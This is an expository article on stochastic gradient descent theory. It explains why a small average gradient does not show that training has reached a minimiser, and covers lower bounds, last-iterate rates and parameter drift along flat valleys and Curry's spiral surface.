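# Why small gradients do not show that stochastic training has reached a minimiser

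## What does a convergence theorem for stochastic gradient descent prove?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks and many other statistical models. It starts from an initial setting of the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changes them in many small steps, each meant to lower a measure of the model's error. A convergence theorem for SGD proves that, under stated assumptions, some quantity becomes small after enough steps. For neural networks, that quantity is usually the slope of the error. Readers tend to take the word "convergence" to mean much more than a small slope.

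### Objective, gradient and noise

The objective F is the function that training is meant to make small. It takes a vector x of d parameters and returns one number, usually an expected loss, which is the average error of the model with parameters x. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) distinguishes the expected risk, an average over the whole data distribution, from the empirical risk, an average over a fixed training set. The theorem below covers either one, as long as the algorithm draws its examples from the matching source.

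The gradient ∇F(x) is the vector of partial derivatives of F at x. It points in the direction in which F rises fastest, and its Euclidean length ‖∇F(x)‖, the gradient norm, measures how fast. Gradient descent takes a step in the opposite direction, computes the gradient at the new point and repeats. With millions of training examples, one exact gradient costs a pass through all of them. SGD makes do with an estimate g_t from a single random example or a small batch:

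x_{t+1} = x_t − η_t g_t

The vector x_t is the iterate, meaning the parameter values at step t. The positive number η_t is the step size, also called the learning rate. The difference between g_t and the true gradient is the gradient noise. For example, if F(x) = x²/2 with a single parameter x, the gradient at x is x itself. From x = 3 with a step size of 0.1, a step using the true gradient leads to 2.7. If noise adds 1 to the gradient or subtracts 1 from it with equal probability, the step leads to 2.6 or 2.8, which average 2.7.

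A gradient describes F at only one point, so any guarantee has to limit how quickly the gradient changes between points. F is L-smooth if ‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y, so the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. For a function of one variable with a second derivative, this means that the second derivative stays between −L and L. The parabola above has L = 1.

A stationary point of a function F is a point where its gradient is zero. Both x² and −x² have a stationary point at zero, which is a minimum of the first and a maximum of the second. The function x² − y² has a stationary point at the origin called a saddle, because the function rises along the x-axis and falls along the y-axis. A minimiser is a point where F takes its lowest value, and a local minimiser is a point where F is lowest among nearby points. The infimum of F, written inf F, is its greatest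 lower bound, which F may approach without reaching.

### The bound, line by line

Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, proved the first explicit rate for SGD on objectives that need not be convex, that is, need not be bowl-shaped. Drori and Shamir (2021), in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points with Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reproduce it in an appendix. The assumptions are few:

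- F is L-smooth, and the starting value F(x_1) lies at most Δ above inf F.
- The estimate g_t is unbiased: given x_t, its average is exactly ∇F(x_t).
- The noise has variance at most σ², meaning that the average of ‖g_t − ∇F(x_t)‖² is at most σ² at every iterate.

For simplicity let the step size be a constant η, no larger than 1/L.

Smoothness comes in first. Walk in a straight line from x to x + v. The change in F is the integral of the slope along the way. That slope starts at ∇F(x)·v, and after a fraction s of the walk it has changed by at most Ls‖v‖². Integrating over s from 0 to 1 gives an inequality that textbooks call the descent lemma:

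F(x + v) ≤ F(x) + ∇F(x)·v + (L/2)‖v‖²

Now put in the SGD step, v = −ηg_t:

F(x_{t+1}) ≤ F(x_t) − η ∇F(x_t)·g_t + (Lη²/2)‖g_t‖²

Next, average over the noise of this one step while holding x_t fixed. Because g_t is unbiased, the middle term becomes −η‖∇F(x_t)‖². The average of ‖g_t‖² is the squared length of the true gradient plus the variance, so at most ‖∇F(x_t)‖² + σ². Together:

E[F(x_{t+1}) | x_t] ≤ F(x_t) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇F(x_t)‖² + Lη²σ²/2

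Since η is at most 1/L, the bracket is at least 1/2. Replace it by 1/2, average over everything that happened before step t, and move the gradient to the left:

(η/2) E‖∇F(x_t)‖² ≤ E F(x_t) − E F(x_{t+1}) + Lη²σ²/2

Add up these inequalities for t = 1 to T. On the right, each intermediate value of F appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only F(x_1) − E F(x_{T+1}) survives. That difference is at most Δ, because F never goes below its infimum. Dividing by ηT/2 gives the theorem:

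(1/T) Σ E‖∇F(x_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ²

The first term arises because F can fall by at most Δ. A step where F is steep lowers it by an amount proportional to the squared gradient, so a long run cannot contain many steep steps. The second term comes from noise, and with a fixed step size it does not shrink however long the run. With L = σ = 1 and η = 0.1, it stays at 0.1, which corresponds to a root-mean-square gradient of about 0.32.

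A smaller η lowers the second term and raises the first. The two balance at η = √(2Δ/(LTσ²)), which respects the limit 1/L once T is at least 2LΔ/σ², and the bound becomes

(1/T) Σ E‖∇F(x_t)‖² ≤ 2√(2LΔσ²/T)

To bring the root-mean-square gradient down to ε, this asks for T = 8LΔσ²/ε⁴ steps. Set L = Δ = σ = 1. A root-mean-square gradient of 0.1 then takes 80,000 steps of size 0.005, and 0.01 takes 800 million steps of size 0.00005. A gradient ten times smaller costs ten thousand times as many steps. The literature calls this the ε⁻⁴ rate. (Ghadimi and Lan write 1/ε², but their ε bounds the squared norm.)

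The constant 8 is larger than necessary, because the bracket is close to 1 for small η and replacing it by 1/2 discards almost half of the descent. Drori and Shamir keep the bracket and get roughly σ√(2LΔ/T), which is half the bound above and has the same exponent of T. With their bound, 20,000 steps suffice for 0.1 and 200 million for 0.01.

### Which gradient is small

The E in the theorem averages over all possible random draws, and the sum averages over the steps of the run. Two other common forms of the guarantee follow. The smallest of the T expected squared gradient norms is at most their average, and the expected squared norm at an iterate picked uniformly at random from the T iterates equals that average. Ghadimi and Lan chose the randomly picked iterate as the output of their method. Returning the iterate with the smallest gradient would give a similar rate, but finding it would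 require estimating the true gradient norm at every step, which would add computation and introduce new errors.

The standard analysis of stochastic gradient descent shows only that the expected gradient norm is close to zero at one of the steps in a run. *Demystifying the Myths and Legends of Non-Convex Convergence of SGD* (Dutta, Bergou and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network whose training on ImageNet takes roughly 600,000 steps. Practitioners keep the last iterate, not a random one, but the last iterate is only one term in the sum that the analysis bounds. Drori and Shamir proved that no fixed continuous rule for computing one output point from the run can have a comparable guarantee across all dimensions.

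For a single run, the theorem bounds the probability of a large gradient. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds λ times its average with probability at most 1/λ. So if the average squared gradient norm is 0.01, a randomly picked iterate has a gradient norm of 0.5 or more with probability at most 4 per cent. Ghadimi and Lan considered this bound's dependence on the failure probability too pessimistic, and proposed running the algorithm several times independently and comparing the candidates' estimated gradients.

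The bounded-variance assumption can also fail, even in a simple regression. If the loss on an example z is (zx)²/2, its gradient is z²x, whose variance is proportional to x², so no single σ² works for every x. The assumption can hold if the iterates stay in a bounded region, but that is a condition on the run, not on F. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Nonconvex Learning without Bounded Gradient Assumptions*, object that it is hard to check in practice and show that the analysis doesn't need it. They require instead that the loss on each example is non-negative and smooth, and that the squared step sizes have a finite sum. The rate for the best iterate stays the same up to a logarithmic factor. The bounded-variance assumption is therefore a convenience, and it does not explain the gap between the theorem and its popular reading.

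### Why theorists settled for the gradient

A bound on F(x) − inf F would be far more useful than a bound on the gradient, but for general smooth functions with many parameters, guaranteeing a small gap can take an impractical number of queries. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) cites a classical result of Nemirovski and Yudin that if the first p derivatives of F change at a limited rate, the worst-case number of queries needed to come within ε of the lowest value grows at least like (1/ε)^(d/p), where d is the number of parameters. For L-smooth functions p is 1, so with 100 parameters, halving the tolerance multiplies this lower bound by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Halving the tolerance on the gradient multiplies the number of queries SGD needs by 16, regardless of the number of parameters.

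Aiming for a local minimiser instead of a global one does not help in general either. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) point out in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* that even testing whether a given point is a local minimum is intractable. The remaining target is an approximately stationary point, which a first-order method can reach with a number of gradient evaluations that does not depend on the dimension.

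Carmon and colleagues write that, for arbitrary smooth functions, a nearly stationary point is "certainly insufficient for any type of optimality". They justify studying such points partly by citing special problems. In phase retrieval (recovering a signal from the magnitudes of measurements) and low-rank matrix completion, mathematicians have shown that, under suitable conditions, every stationary point of the relevant kind is a global minimum or close to one. A theorem about gradients then also applies to minimisers, but only because this property of F has been proved separately.

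Newer theorems for non-convex objectives still aim for a small gradient. In *LongTails*, Tyurin, Pham and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search for better optimisation methods and prove their guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and obtained more than 100 new results. Every theorem in their format must state its assumptions and its criterion of success. In their introductory convex example, the assumptions include a minimiser within a known distance of the start, and success means that F at the output lies within ε of its minimum. One of the new results concerns Adam, a relative of SGD that rescales the step for each parameter separately, on smooth non-convex objectives. The machine-checked proof establishes only that the expected gradient norm is at most ε at a uniformly sampled iterate. The number of gradient estimates needed grows like ε to the power −2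 − α/(α − 1), where α, between 1 and 2, describes how heavy the tails of the noise are. For noise of finite variance, α is 2 and the exponent is again −4.

### Why the rate cannot be improved

Under the stated assumptions, a sharper proof could not improve the ε⁻⁴ rate for SGD. For any number of steps T, Drori and Shamir construct an L-smooth function and a noise distribution for which the gradient has the same length at every iterate, with a squared norm of about (σ/2)√(LΔ/T). This is smaller than the upper bound, taken with their sharper constant, by a factor of 2√2.

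F slopes gently down along the first coordinate, and each step moves a little way down this slope. The noise at each step also pushes the iterate, with equal probability in either direction, along a coordinate that no earlier step has touched. Along that coordinate, F has a bump shaped so that the iterate always lands at a point where F is higher but the bump is level. Larger steps decrease F more along the first coordinate but increase it more on the bumps, which is the same trade-off as in the upper bound. The total descent stays within Δ, and the algorithm encounters the same gentle slope from the first step to the last. Choosing the step size adaptively does not help if it depends only on the lengths and inner products of the vectors seen so far, as it does in the usual adaptive schemes. Returning a non-negative weighted combination of the iterates does not help either.

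With L = Δ = σ = 1, the numbers of steps are as follows.

| Root-mean-square gradient | Enough with exact gradients | Enough for SGD (derivation above) | Enough for SGD (sharper constant) | Needed by SGD in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 80,000 | 20,000 | about 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 800 million | 200 million | about 25 million |

The column for exact gradients uses the bound 2LΔ/ε² for ordinary gradient descent, which also follows from the derivation above with σ = 0 and η = 1/L. Most of the iterations in the SGD bound are due to gradient noise.

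The bumpy function is contrived and needs one dimension per step, but a second result of Drori and Shamir needs neither the bumps nor the contrived noise. They take a convex quadratic with Gaussian noise and the usual step-size schedules, and show that with high probability no iterate has a squared gradient norm below a constant times 1/√T. If the step sizes are small, they choose a quadratic so wide and shallow that the steps, added together, are too short to get far down it. If the step sizes are larger, the noise keeps the gradient up. Because the quadratic depends on T, the result does not show that SGD stays slow forever on any single function. It does rule out a better guarantee for all smooth functions, or even for all smooth convex ones, unless the algorithm does something more elaborate with its iterates.

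In the non-convex case, no algorithm that works from unbiased, bounded-variance gradient estimates has a better worst-case rate than SGD. Arjevani and colleagues proved that every such algorithm, including randomised ones, needs at least a constant times ΔLσ²/ε⁴ queries to reach a point with gradient norm below ε on some L-smooth function. SGD matches this bound up to a constant. Their hard function is a chain in which the algorithm must discover on the order of LΔ/ε² coordinates one after another. Because of the noise, each query reveals the next coordinate only with probability of order ε²/σ². Each discovery therefore takes about σ²/ε² queries, which gives a total of order ΔLσ²/ε⁴.

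A faster rate requires stronger assumptions. If the gradient estimate for each fixed example also changes smoothly with x, in a mean-square sense, and the algorithm may query the same example at two points, then variance-reduction methods reach a rate of ε⁻³, which Arjevani and colleagues show is also optimal under these assumptions. These refinements change how fast the gradient becomes small, but a small gradient is still the criterion of success.

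### What the derivation leaves out

The only distance in the non-convex proof is between x_t and the next iterate, so the proof does not track how far x_t is from a minimiser. When F is convex and has a minimiser x*, Ghadimi and Lan analyse the same algorithm differently. They follow the squared distance ‖x_t − x*‖² from step to step and use convexity to turn it into a bound on F(x_t) − F(x*).

The bound also does not confine the iterates. The number of steps times the step size times the root-mean-square gradient limits how far the gradient part of the steps can carry the parameters in total. In the example with L = Δ = σ = 1, this limit is 80,000 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 40 units for a gradient of 0.1. For a gradient ten times smaller, the limit is ten times larger, at 800 million × 0.00005 × 0.01 = 400 units. Weissmann notes that even for gradient descent without noise, it is in general unclear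 whether the iterates have a limit point.

The proof also does not assume that F has a minimiser. The only global fact it uses about F is that F is bounded below, which is equally true of a function that keeps decreasing towards a finite infimum without reaching it.

The derivation gives its weakest guarantee for the value of F. Dropping the gradients from the summed inequality and keeping E F(x_{T+1}) shows that the expected final value is at most F(x_1) + TLη²σ²/2, and at the balanced step size the last term equals Δ. So the derivation guarantees a small average gradient but still allows the expected loss to be higher at the end of training than at the start, by as much as the whole initial gap.

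Many readers nonetheless take from such a theorem that the iterates converge to a minimiser of the intended objective, meaning the quantity that the designer wants minimised. To get there from the bound, one would have to establish each of the following claims as well:

1. The gradient is small at the final iterate, the one that practitioners keep, and not merely on average over the run.
2. The parameters settle on a single point instead of drifting on while the gradient shrinks.
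3. F has a minimiser, so that there is something to converge to.
4. A point with a small gradient lies close to a minimiser, or at least has a value of F close to the lowest.
5. The point that the iterates approach is a minimum, and a global one, rather than a saddle or a maximum.
6. The loss of the network in question is smooth enough for its gradient norm to measure closeness to a stationary point.
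7. Real training runs, with the step sizes and durations that practitioners use, do drive the gradient towards zero.
8. The gradient that shrinks belongs to the intended objective, which can fail when, for example, the gradient estimates are biased.

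## Does a small average gradient make the final gradient small?

Write a_t for the gradient norm ‖∇F(x_t)‖ at step t of a single run. Theorems about SGD make at least five different statements about the numbers a_1, a_2, a_3 and so on, and the word "convergence" gets attached to all of them:

1. Small minimum: at least one of a_1, …, a_T is below ε.
2. Small average: the mean of a_1, …, a_T is below ε.
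3. Small at a random iterate: for an index t drawn uniformly from 1 to T, the expected value of a_t is below ε.
4. Lower limit zero: for every ε > 0, the sequence keeps returning below ε, however long the run continues.
5. Limit zero: for every ε > 0, there is a step after which a_t stays below ε for good.

The average gradient norm over a run equals the expected norm at a step chosen uniformly at random. If the gradient norm converges to zero, its average tends to zero as the run gets longer, and if the average tends to zero, the lower limit of the norm is zero. Neither implication can be reversed. A small minimum over the run is weaker still, because a single step with a small gradient is enough to produce it.

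Suppose a_t is 1 when t is a power of two and 0 otherwise. Eleven of the first 1,024 terms are 1, so their average is 11/1,024, or about 0.011, and a randomly drawn term is 0 with almost 99 per cent probability, but the last term is 1. As the sequence continues, its average tends to zero, but the terms do not converge because there is always another power of two. Swapping the zeros and ones leaves the lower limit at zero and raises the average of the first 1,024 terms to 0.989.

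This example is a sequence of numbers, not a run of SGD, so it shows only that arithmetic alone does not make the last term small when the average is small. The derivation of the average-norm bound does constrain the last iterate, but only weakly. At the balanced step size, the expected final value of F exceeds inf F by at most 2Δ. An L-smooth function also satisfies ‖∇F(x)‖² ≤ 2L(F(x) − inf F), since otherwise a step of length ‖∇F(x)‖/L against the gradient would take F below its infimum. With L = Δ = 1, the root-mean-square gradient is therefore at most 2 at the end. The same inequality bounds it by √2 ≈ 1.41 at the start, so this argument does not guarantee that the gradient gets smaller.

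### A gradient that is large exactly when the run stops

A better proof would not help in general. The first theorem of Drori and Shamir covers every deterministic method that meets two conditions. Its iterates and output must depend continuously on the earlier points and gradients. And if every gradient it receives is zero, it must stay within some finite distance of its starting point, though that distance may depend on the number of steps T. SGD meets both conditions, whether it returns the last iterate, the average of all iterates or any other fixed weighted combination.

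For any such method, any T, any noise of bounded variance and any δ between 0 and 1, there are a twice-differentiable function F and a starting point for which the gradient at the output has norm at least 1/2 with probability at least 1 − δ. F has smoothness constant 2, and its value at the starting point is at most 1 above inf F. F needs only one variable if there is no noise, but may need many if there is.

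The proof without noise uses an S-shaped function. It equals −1/2 to the left of −1 and 1/2 to the right of 1, and rises smoothly in between, with its steepest slope of 1 at zero. If the method starts far out on either plateau, all the gradients are zero, so the output is also far out on the same side. The output changes continuously with the starting point, so by the intermediate value theorem some starting point between these two extremes gives an output of exactly zero, where the slope is 1.

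For gradient descent with a step size of 0.5, we can find this starting point by working backwards from zero. A run that reaches zero after one step starts at 0.366, one that takes two steps starts at 0.560, and one that takes 1,000 steps starts at about 0.999, just inside the edge of the upper plateau. The slope there is about two millionths, so the parameter hardly moves for most of the run, then moves quickly to zero near the end. The 1,000 steps cover a distance of about 1, so their gradients add up to about 2. Including the final point, the average gradient norm is about 0.003. Only the last five of the 1,001 points have a gradient above 0.1, and at the last point it is 1. Unlike the powers of two, these gradients come from an actual run.

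Noise could disturb this timing, but its effect can be made small in high dimension. Drori and Shamir let F depend on only one coordinate of the parameter vector, through the same S-curve, and choose the coordinate with the least noise. The total variance at each step is at most σ², split across d coordinates, so in at least one coordinate the variance never exceeds Tσ²/d during the run. For a fixed T, this bound tends to zero as d grows. With enough dimensions, the run along the chosen coordinate therefore follows the noiseless one as closely as needed, with probability as close to one as needed. Adding random perturbations of fixed variance to the iterates does not help, because their variance is also split across the coordinates.

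The theorem shows that a small average gradient does not guarantee a small final gradient, but it does not show that large final gradients are common. In the example, the gradient exceeds 0.1 at only seven iterates, however long the run, and the final gradient is large because the run stops at one of them. Ten more steps would reduce the gradient to about 0.011.

Returning a random iterate works for the same reason. For any index fixed in advance, one could choose F so that the steep part falls there. But the average-norm bound means that the gradient cannot be large at most indices, so an index drawn independently of F will probably miss the steep part. In the example, a uniformly drawn iterate has about a 0.5% chance of having a gradient above 0.1. Ghadimi and Lan describe two equivalent ways to do this, either drawing a random stopping time before the run or completing the run and then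 picking one of its iterates at random. They introduced the random index to prove complexity results, not to avoid computing the remaining steps.

If the step size varies, the derivation weights each squared gradient by its step size, and the random index must be drawn with the same weights. Under a schedule that falls linearly to zero, the last tenth of the run carries only 1 per cent of the weight, so the bound is weakest for the iterates closest to the final one, which practitioners keep.

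A more elaborate output rule can also get around the theorem. Drori and Shamir mention a method of Fang and colleagues that averages a stretch of iterates at the end of the run and chooses where the stretch begins by checking how far the iterates have moved. This rule is not continuous, and its guarantee depends on the dimension, so it does not contradict the theorem.

### On a fixed function, the gradients do vanish

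In Drori and Shamir's theorem, the function is chosen after the number of steps. Weissmann instead fixes the function and lets the run continue forever. The step sizes satisfy the classical conditions that their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite, as with η_t = 1/t. F must be L-smooth and bounded below, and the variance of the noise may grow at most in proportion to 1 + F(x) − inf F. Weissmann proves that F(x_t) then converges almost surely, meaning with probability one over the randomness of the run, and that the lower limit of the gradient norm is zero. The central step is to show that the sum of η_t‖∇F(x_t)‖² over the whole run is finite. Since the step sizes have an infinite sum, the gradient norm cannot stay above any positive level forever.

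But a finite sum does not exclude isolated spikes. With η_t = 1/t, the sum for the powers-of-two sequence is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Proving that the limit is zero, and not just the lower limit, also requires using the fact that the iterates move slowly. On a function with L = 1, the gradient can fall from 1 to 0 only if the parameters move a distance of at least 1. Starting at step 1,024 with η_t = 1/t, no noise and gradients of norm at most 1, that takes at least about 1,760 steps, so a spike cannot last for a single step.

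Dereich and Kassing (2021), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent Schemes for Łojasiewicz-Landscapes*, turn this into a short proof. They trace the result about the lower limit to Polyak and Tsypkin in 1973 and the result about the limit to Walk in 1992. Their own version applies to runs that stay bounded. For an L-smooth F, unbiased noise of bounded variance and the step sizes above, it goes as follows:

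- Suppose that the gradient norm exceeds some δ > 0 at infinitely many steps. By smoothness, it remains at least δ/2 as long as the iterate stays within ε = δ/(2L) of such a point.
- The noise terms, each multiplied by its step size, form a series that converges almost surely. Late in the run, the noise can therefore carry the iterate no further than ε/2.
- The gradients have to supply the rest of the distance. If their norm is at most κ in the bounded region, this takes steps whose sizes add up to at least about ε/(2κ).
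- Each such episode therefore adds at least about (δ/2)² · ε/(2κ) to the sum of η_t‖∇F(x_t)‖². Infinitely many episodes would make the sum infinite, but it is finite.

With L = κ = 1 and δ = 0.1, each episode contributes at least 0.0000625 to the sum. If the whole sum is 1, at most 16,000 episodes can occur after the noise has died down. This limits the number of episodes, but not when the last one happens.

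The assumption that the run stays bounded is not always necessary. Patel and Zhang (2021), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonconvex Functions with General Noise Models*, prove that if F is L-smooth everywhere and the growth of the noise is bounded in terms of the gap in F and the squared gradient, the gradient norm tends to zero both almost surely and in expectation, even on runs that go off to infinity. The values of F converge, and smoothness turns a bound on the values into a bound on the gradients. Lei and colleagues also show that the expected gradient norm at the individual iterate tends to zero when the loss on each example is smooth and non-negative. They obtain no rate for this convergence, and call the analysis "much more challenging" than that of the minimum gradient norm over the iterates.

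The classical conditions exclude the schedule η_t = 1/√t, because its squares add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. Yet this schedule gives nearly the best rate for the smallest gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (Jin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) covers it, along with schedules that shrink more slowly, and again proves that the gradient tends to zero almost surely. The proof assumes that F grows to infinity in every direction and is differentiable as many times as it has parameters, and that higher moments of the noise are bounded. The step size still has to shrink. On F(x) = x²/2 with noise of variance 1 and a constant step size of 0.1, the gradient does not tend to zero but keeps fluctuating, with a root mean square that settles at about 0.23.

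The limit theorems seem to contradict Drori and Shamir, but the two results choose things in a different order. Leaving the noise aside, they read:

For every T there is an F such that ‖∇F(x_T)‖ ≥ 1/2.

For every F and every ε > 0 there is an N such that ‖∇F(x_t)‖ < ε for all t ≥ N.

The number N depends on F, on the starting point and, with noise, on the random draws. On the S-curve, the gradient tends to zero from every starting point, but starting closer to the edge of the plateau can delay the fall to any chosen step. No single N works for all functions. A real training run stops after a fixed number of steps, and the limit theorems do not show whether it has passed step N by then.

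### Rates for the last iterate

If F is convex and has a minimiser, theorems give a convergence rate for the last iterate x_T, usually as a bound on the gap F(x_T) − inf F. If F is also L-smooth, this bounds the final gradient too, because ‖∇F(x)‖² ≤ 2L(F(x) − inf F).

*Last-Iterate Complexity of SGD for Convex and Smooth Stochastic Problems* (Garrigos, Cortild and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of order ln T/√T on the expected gap, assuming only that the noise has finite variance at a minimiser, rather than the same variance bound everywhere. The constants are large. With L = 1, an initial distance of 1 to a minimiser and a variance of 1 there, the bound after 80,000 steps is about 0.58, even with the most favourable step size the paper allows. Smoothness alone limits the initial gap to 0.5. After a million steps, the bound is about 0.18.

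The logarithm depends on whether T is known in advance. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Unbounded Problems* (Vaidyan, Alacaoglu and Friedlander, 2026) removes it when the step sizes may depend on T, but keeps a rate of ln T/√T for a schedule that has to work at every stopping time. *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal* (Kornowski and Shamir, 2026) proves that, for convex functions of bounded slope on a bounded domain, no schedule fixed without knowledge of T can achieve a better rate than √(ln T/T), even with exact gradients. Part of the difficulty is that a large step harms the final result if the run stops right after it, while a schedule of small steps makes too little progress.

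The last iterate of AdaGrad, an adaptive method that shrinks its steps according to past gradients, has a much larger worst-case gap than the averaged iterate. *Last Iterate Convergence of AdaGrad-Norm for Convex Non-Smooth Optimization* (2026) proves that the worst-case gap is of order T^(−1/4) at the last iterate, compared with T^(−1/2) at the averaged iterate. After a million steps, ignoring constants, that is 0.032 against 0.001. Averaging helps in convex problems because F at an average of points is at most the average of its values at those points. This fails without convexity, and Drori and Shamir's theorem applies to averages as well.

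The rates for SGD so far concern expectations, which average over all possible runs at a given step, whereas an almost sure rate describes a single run as the number of steps goes to infinity. Neither implies the other. For example, let b_t be 1 with probability 1/t and 0 otherwise, independently for each t. Its expectation tends to zero, but because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, b_t equals 1 infinitely often with probability one. Now let b_t be t² with probability 1/t² and 0 otherwise. Its expectation is always 1, but with probability one only finitely many terms differ from zero.

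For SGD on smooth convex functions, Ou, Paudice and Wang (2026) show in *Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD* that the best almost sure rate for the gap at the last iterate is T^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, although the expected gap can fall almost as fast as T^(−1/2). A rough calculation gives the exponent 1/3. After T steps of size η, a very flat direction can still leave a gap of order 1/(Tη). The largest of T noise terms with finite variance can be of order almost √T. It moves the iterate by about η√T, which raises F by about η²T in a quadratic valley. The two effects balance at η = T^(−2/3), where both are T^(−1/3). If a constraint puts the minimum on a boundary where F still slopes, the noise raises F by about η√T instead, and the same calculation gives T^(−1/4).

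Rare, large shocks are essential to this result. Ou and colleagues note that with light-tailed noise, moving from high-probability bounds to almost sure ones adds only logarithmic factors. *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Li, Chen and Wang, 2026) studies an intermediate requirement, a bound that holds at all steps simultaneously with a prescribed probability. Under standard noise assumptions, a bound of order h(T)/√T is possible exactly when the sum of 1/h(2^j)² over j is finite. The choice h(T) = √(ln T) just fails this condition, because the sum is then a multiple of the divergent series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, but a slightly larger h satisfies it.

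| Convex result | Main conditions | Sense of the bound | Gap at the last iterate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrigos and colleagues | smooth convex loss on each example, T known | expectation | ln T/√T |
| Vaidyan and colleagues | second moment of the gradient estimates may grow with the squared distance from the start | expectation | ln T/√T, or 1/√T with T known |
| Kornowski and Shamir | bounded domain and second moments, T unknown | expectation | √(ln T/T), optimal |
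| Li and colleagues | smooth, unconstrained, standard noise | all steps at once, with a prescribed probability | just above √(ln T/T), optimal |
| Ou and colleagues | smooth, minimiser with zero gradient, finite second moments | almost surely | T^(−1/3) up to logarithms, optimal |

For general non-convex objectives, the rates described so far apply to the smallest gradient, to the average or to a randomly chosen iterate, but not to the last iterate. *Convergence Rate for the Last Iterate of Stochastic Gradient Descent Schemes* (Hudiani, 2025) proves almost sure rates for the last iterate when the loss is convex. Without convexity, and with steps of order t^(−p) for a p between 1/2 and 1, it proves that the smallest squared gradient norm so far shrinks faster than t^(p−1). A rate for the last iterate is missing because, by Drori and Shamir's theorem, no bound in terms of L, Δ, σ and T alone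 can force the final gradient towards zero.

A rate for the final iterate therefore needs an assumption about the shape of F. Convexity is one such assumption, but a weaker one can be enough. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition requires the squared gradient norm to be at least 2μ times the gap between F and its minimum, for some μ > 0. Lei and colleagues prove that under this condition and smoothness, with steps of size 2/(μ(t+1)), the expected gap at the last iterate falls like 1/t. The condition excludes the S-curve because the gradient is zero on its upper plateau, where F is 1 above the minimum.

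## If the gradients go to zero, do the parameters settle on one point?

If the gradient and step size both tend to zero, the parameters move less and less at each step. But these shrinking steps can add up to an unlimited distance, just as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. So a proof that the gradient tends to zero does not show that the parameters settle on one point.

### A random walk along a flat valley

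The function F(x, y) = x²/2 does not depend on y, so its minimisers fill the whole line x = 0. Its true gradient is (x, 0), which pulls x back towards zero but has no effect on y. Suppose that at every step the noise adds 1 or −1 to each component of the gradient estimate, independently and with equal probability, and that the run starts at y = 0. Each step then moves y up or down at random by the step size, so after T steps the variance of y is the sum of the squared step sizes.

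With η_t = t^(−1/2), the variance of y after T steps is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, or about ln T + 0.58. After a million steps it is 14.4, which is a standard deviation of 3.8. The noise keeps the average of x² at about half the current step size, so the gradient tends to zero. But the variance of y grows without limit, and with probability one y passes every value infinitely often in both directions. This happens very slowly, since the variance takes nearly two trillion steps to double from 14.4.

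With η_t = 1/t, the squared step sizes add up to only π²/6, or about 1.64, and y converges almost surely. Its limit is random, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 across runs.

| Step size | Root-mean-square gradient after a million steps | Standard deviation of y after a million steps | Standard deviation of y in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 100 | infinite |
| t^(−1/2) | 0.022 | 3.8 | infinite |
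| t^(−3/4) | 0.0040 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1/t | 0.0010 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The schedule 1/t looks best in this table only because F is steep enough across the valley. If F were 0.005x² instead, a million noiseless steps of size 1/t would reduce x by only 13 per cent, while steps of size t^(−1/2) would reduce it to about two billionths of its starting value. The usual gradient-norm rates also rely on steps of order t^(−1/2). The constant step size that balances the average-gradient bound is η = √(2Δ/(LTσ²)). Over T steps of this size, the noise terms alone add up to a displacement with mean square Tη²σ² = 2Δ/L, which does not depend on T. A longer run therefore lowers the bound without reducing how far the noise moves the parameters along a flat direction.

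This can also happen in a valley of finite length. If the valley floor forms a ring, the same random walk moves the parameters back and forth around it, so they stay bounded but do not converge.

The walk does not increase F, because every point on the valley floor is a minimiser. But it matters if the minimisers differ in something F does not measure, such as the error on new data. It also matters to anyone who averages the iterates hoping for a better final point. Dereich and Kassing remark that, apart from very particular examples, averaging can help only if the iterates converge.

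### Circling for ever without noise

The parameters can keep moving even when the gradients are exact. In 1944 the mathematician Haskell Curry described a surface that is zero on the unit circle and positive elsewhere, with a spiral gully that winds around the circle infinitely often. A path of steepest descent follows the gully and comes arbitrarily close to every point of the circle. Gruen (2024), in *Non-Sufficiency of Smoothness in the Gradient Conjecture*, traces such "Mexican hat" functions from Curry through a 1982 textbook by Palis and de Melo to Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*. In slides with the same title, Mahony, Absil and Andrews (2004) give an explicit formula. In polar coordinates, with u = 1/(1 − r²), it is

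f(r, θ) = e^(−u) · [1 − 4r⁴/(4r⁴ + (1 − r²)⁴) · sin(θ − u)] for r < 1,

and f = 0 for r ≥ 1. The function is positive inside the unit circle, and every point on the circle is a minimiser. Near the circle f has derivatives of every order.

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, so that a point moves with velocity −∇f. On the Mexican hat, one path of the flow satisfies θ = 1/(1 − r²) exactly. This path has made less than one full turn at r = 0.9, about 8 turns at r = 0.99, and almost 80 at r = 0.999.

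The sine term vanishes along this path, so f = e^(−u). Differentiating shows that near the circle u grows at a rate of about e^(−u), so the angle grows like the logarithm of time. Each full turn multiplies the elapsed time by about e^(2π) ≈ 535. The gradient norm falls like 1/t.

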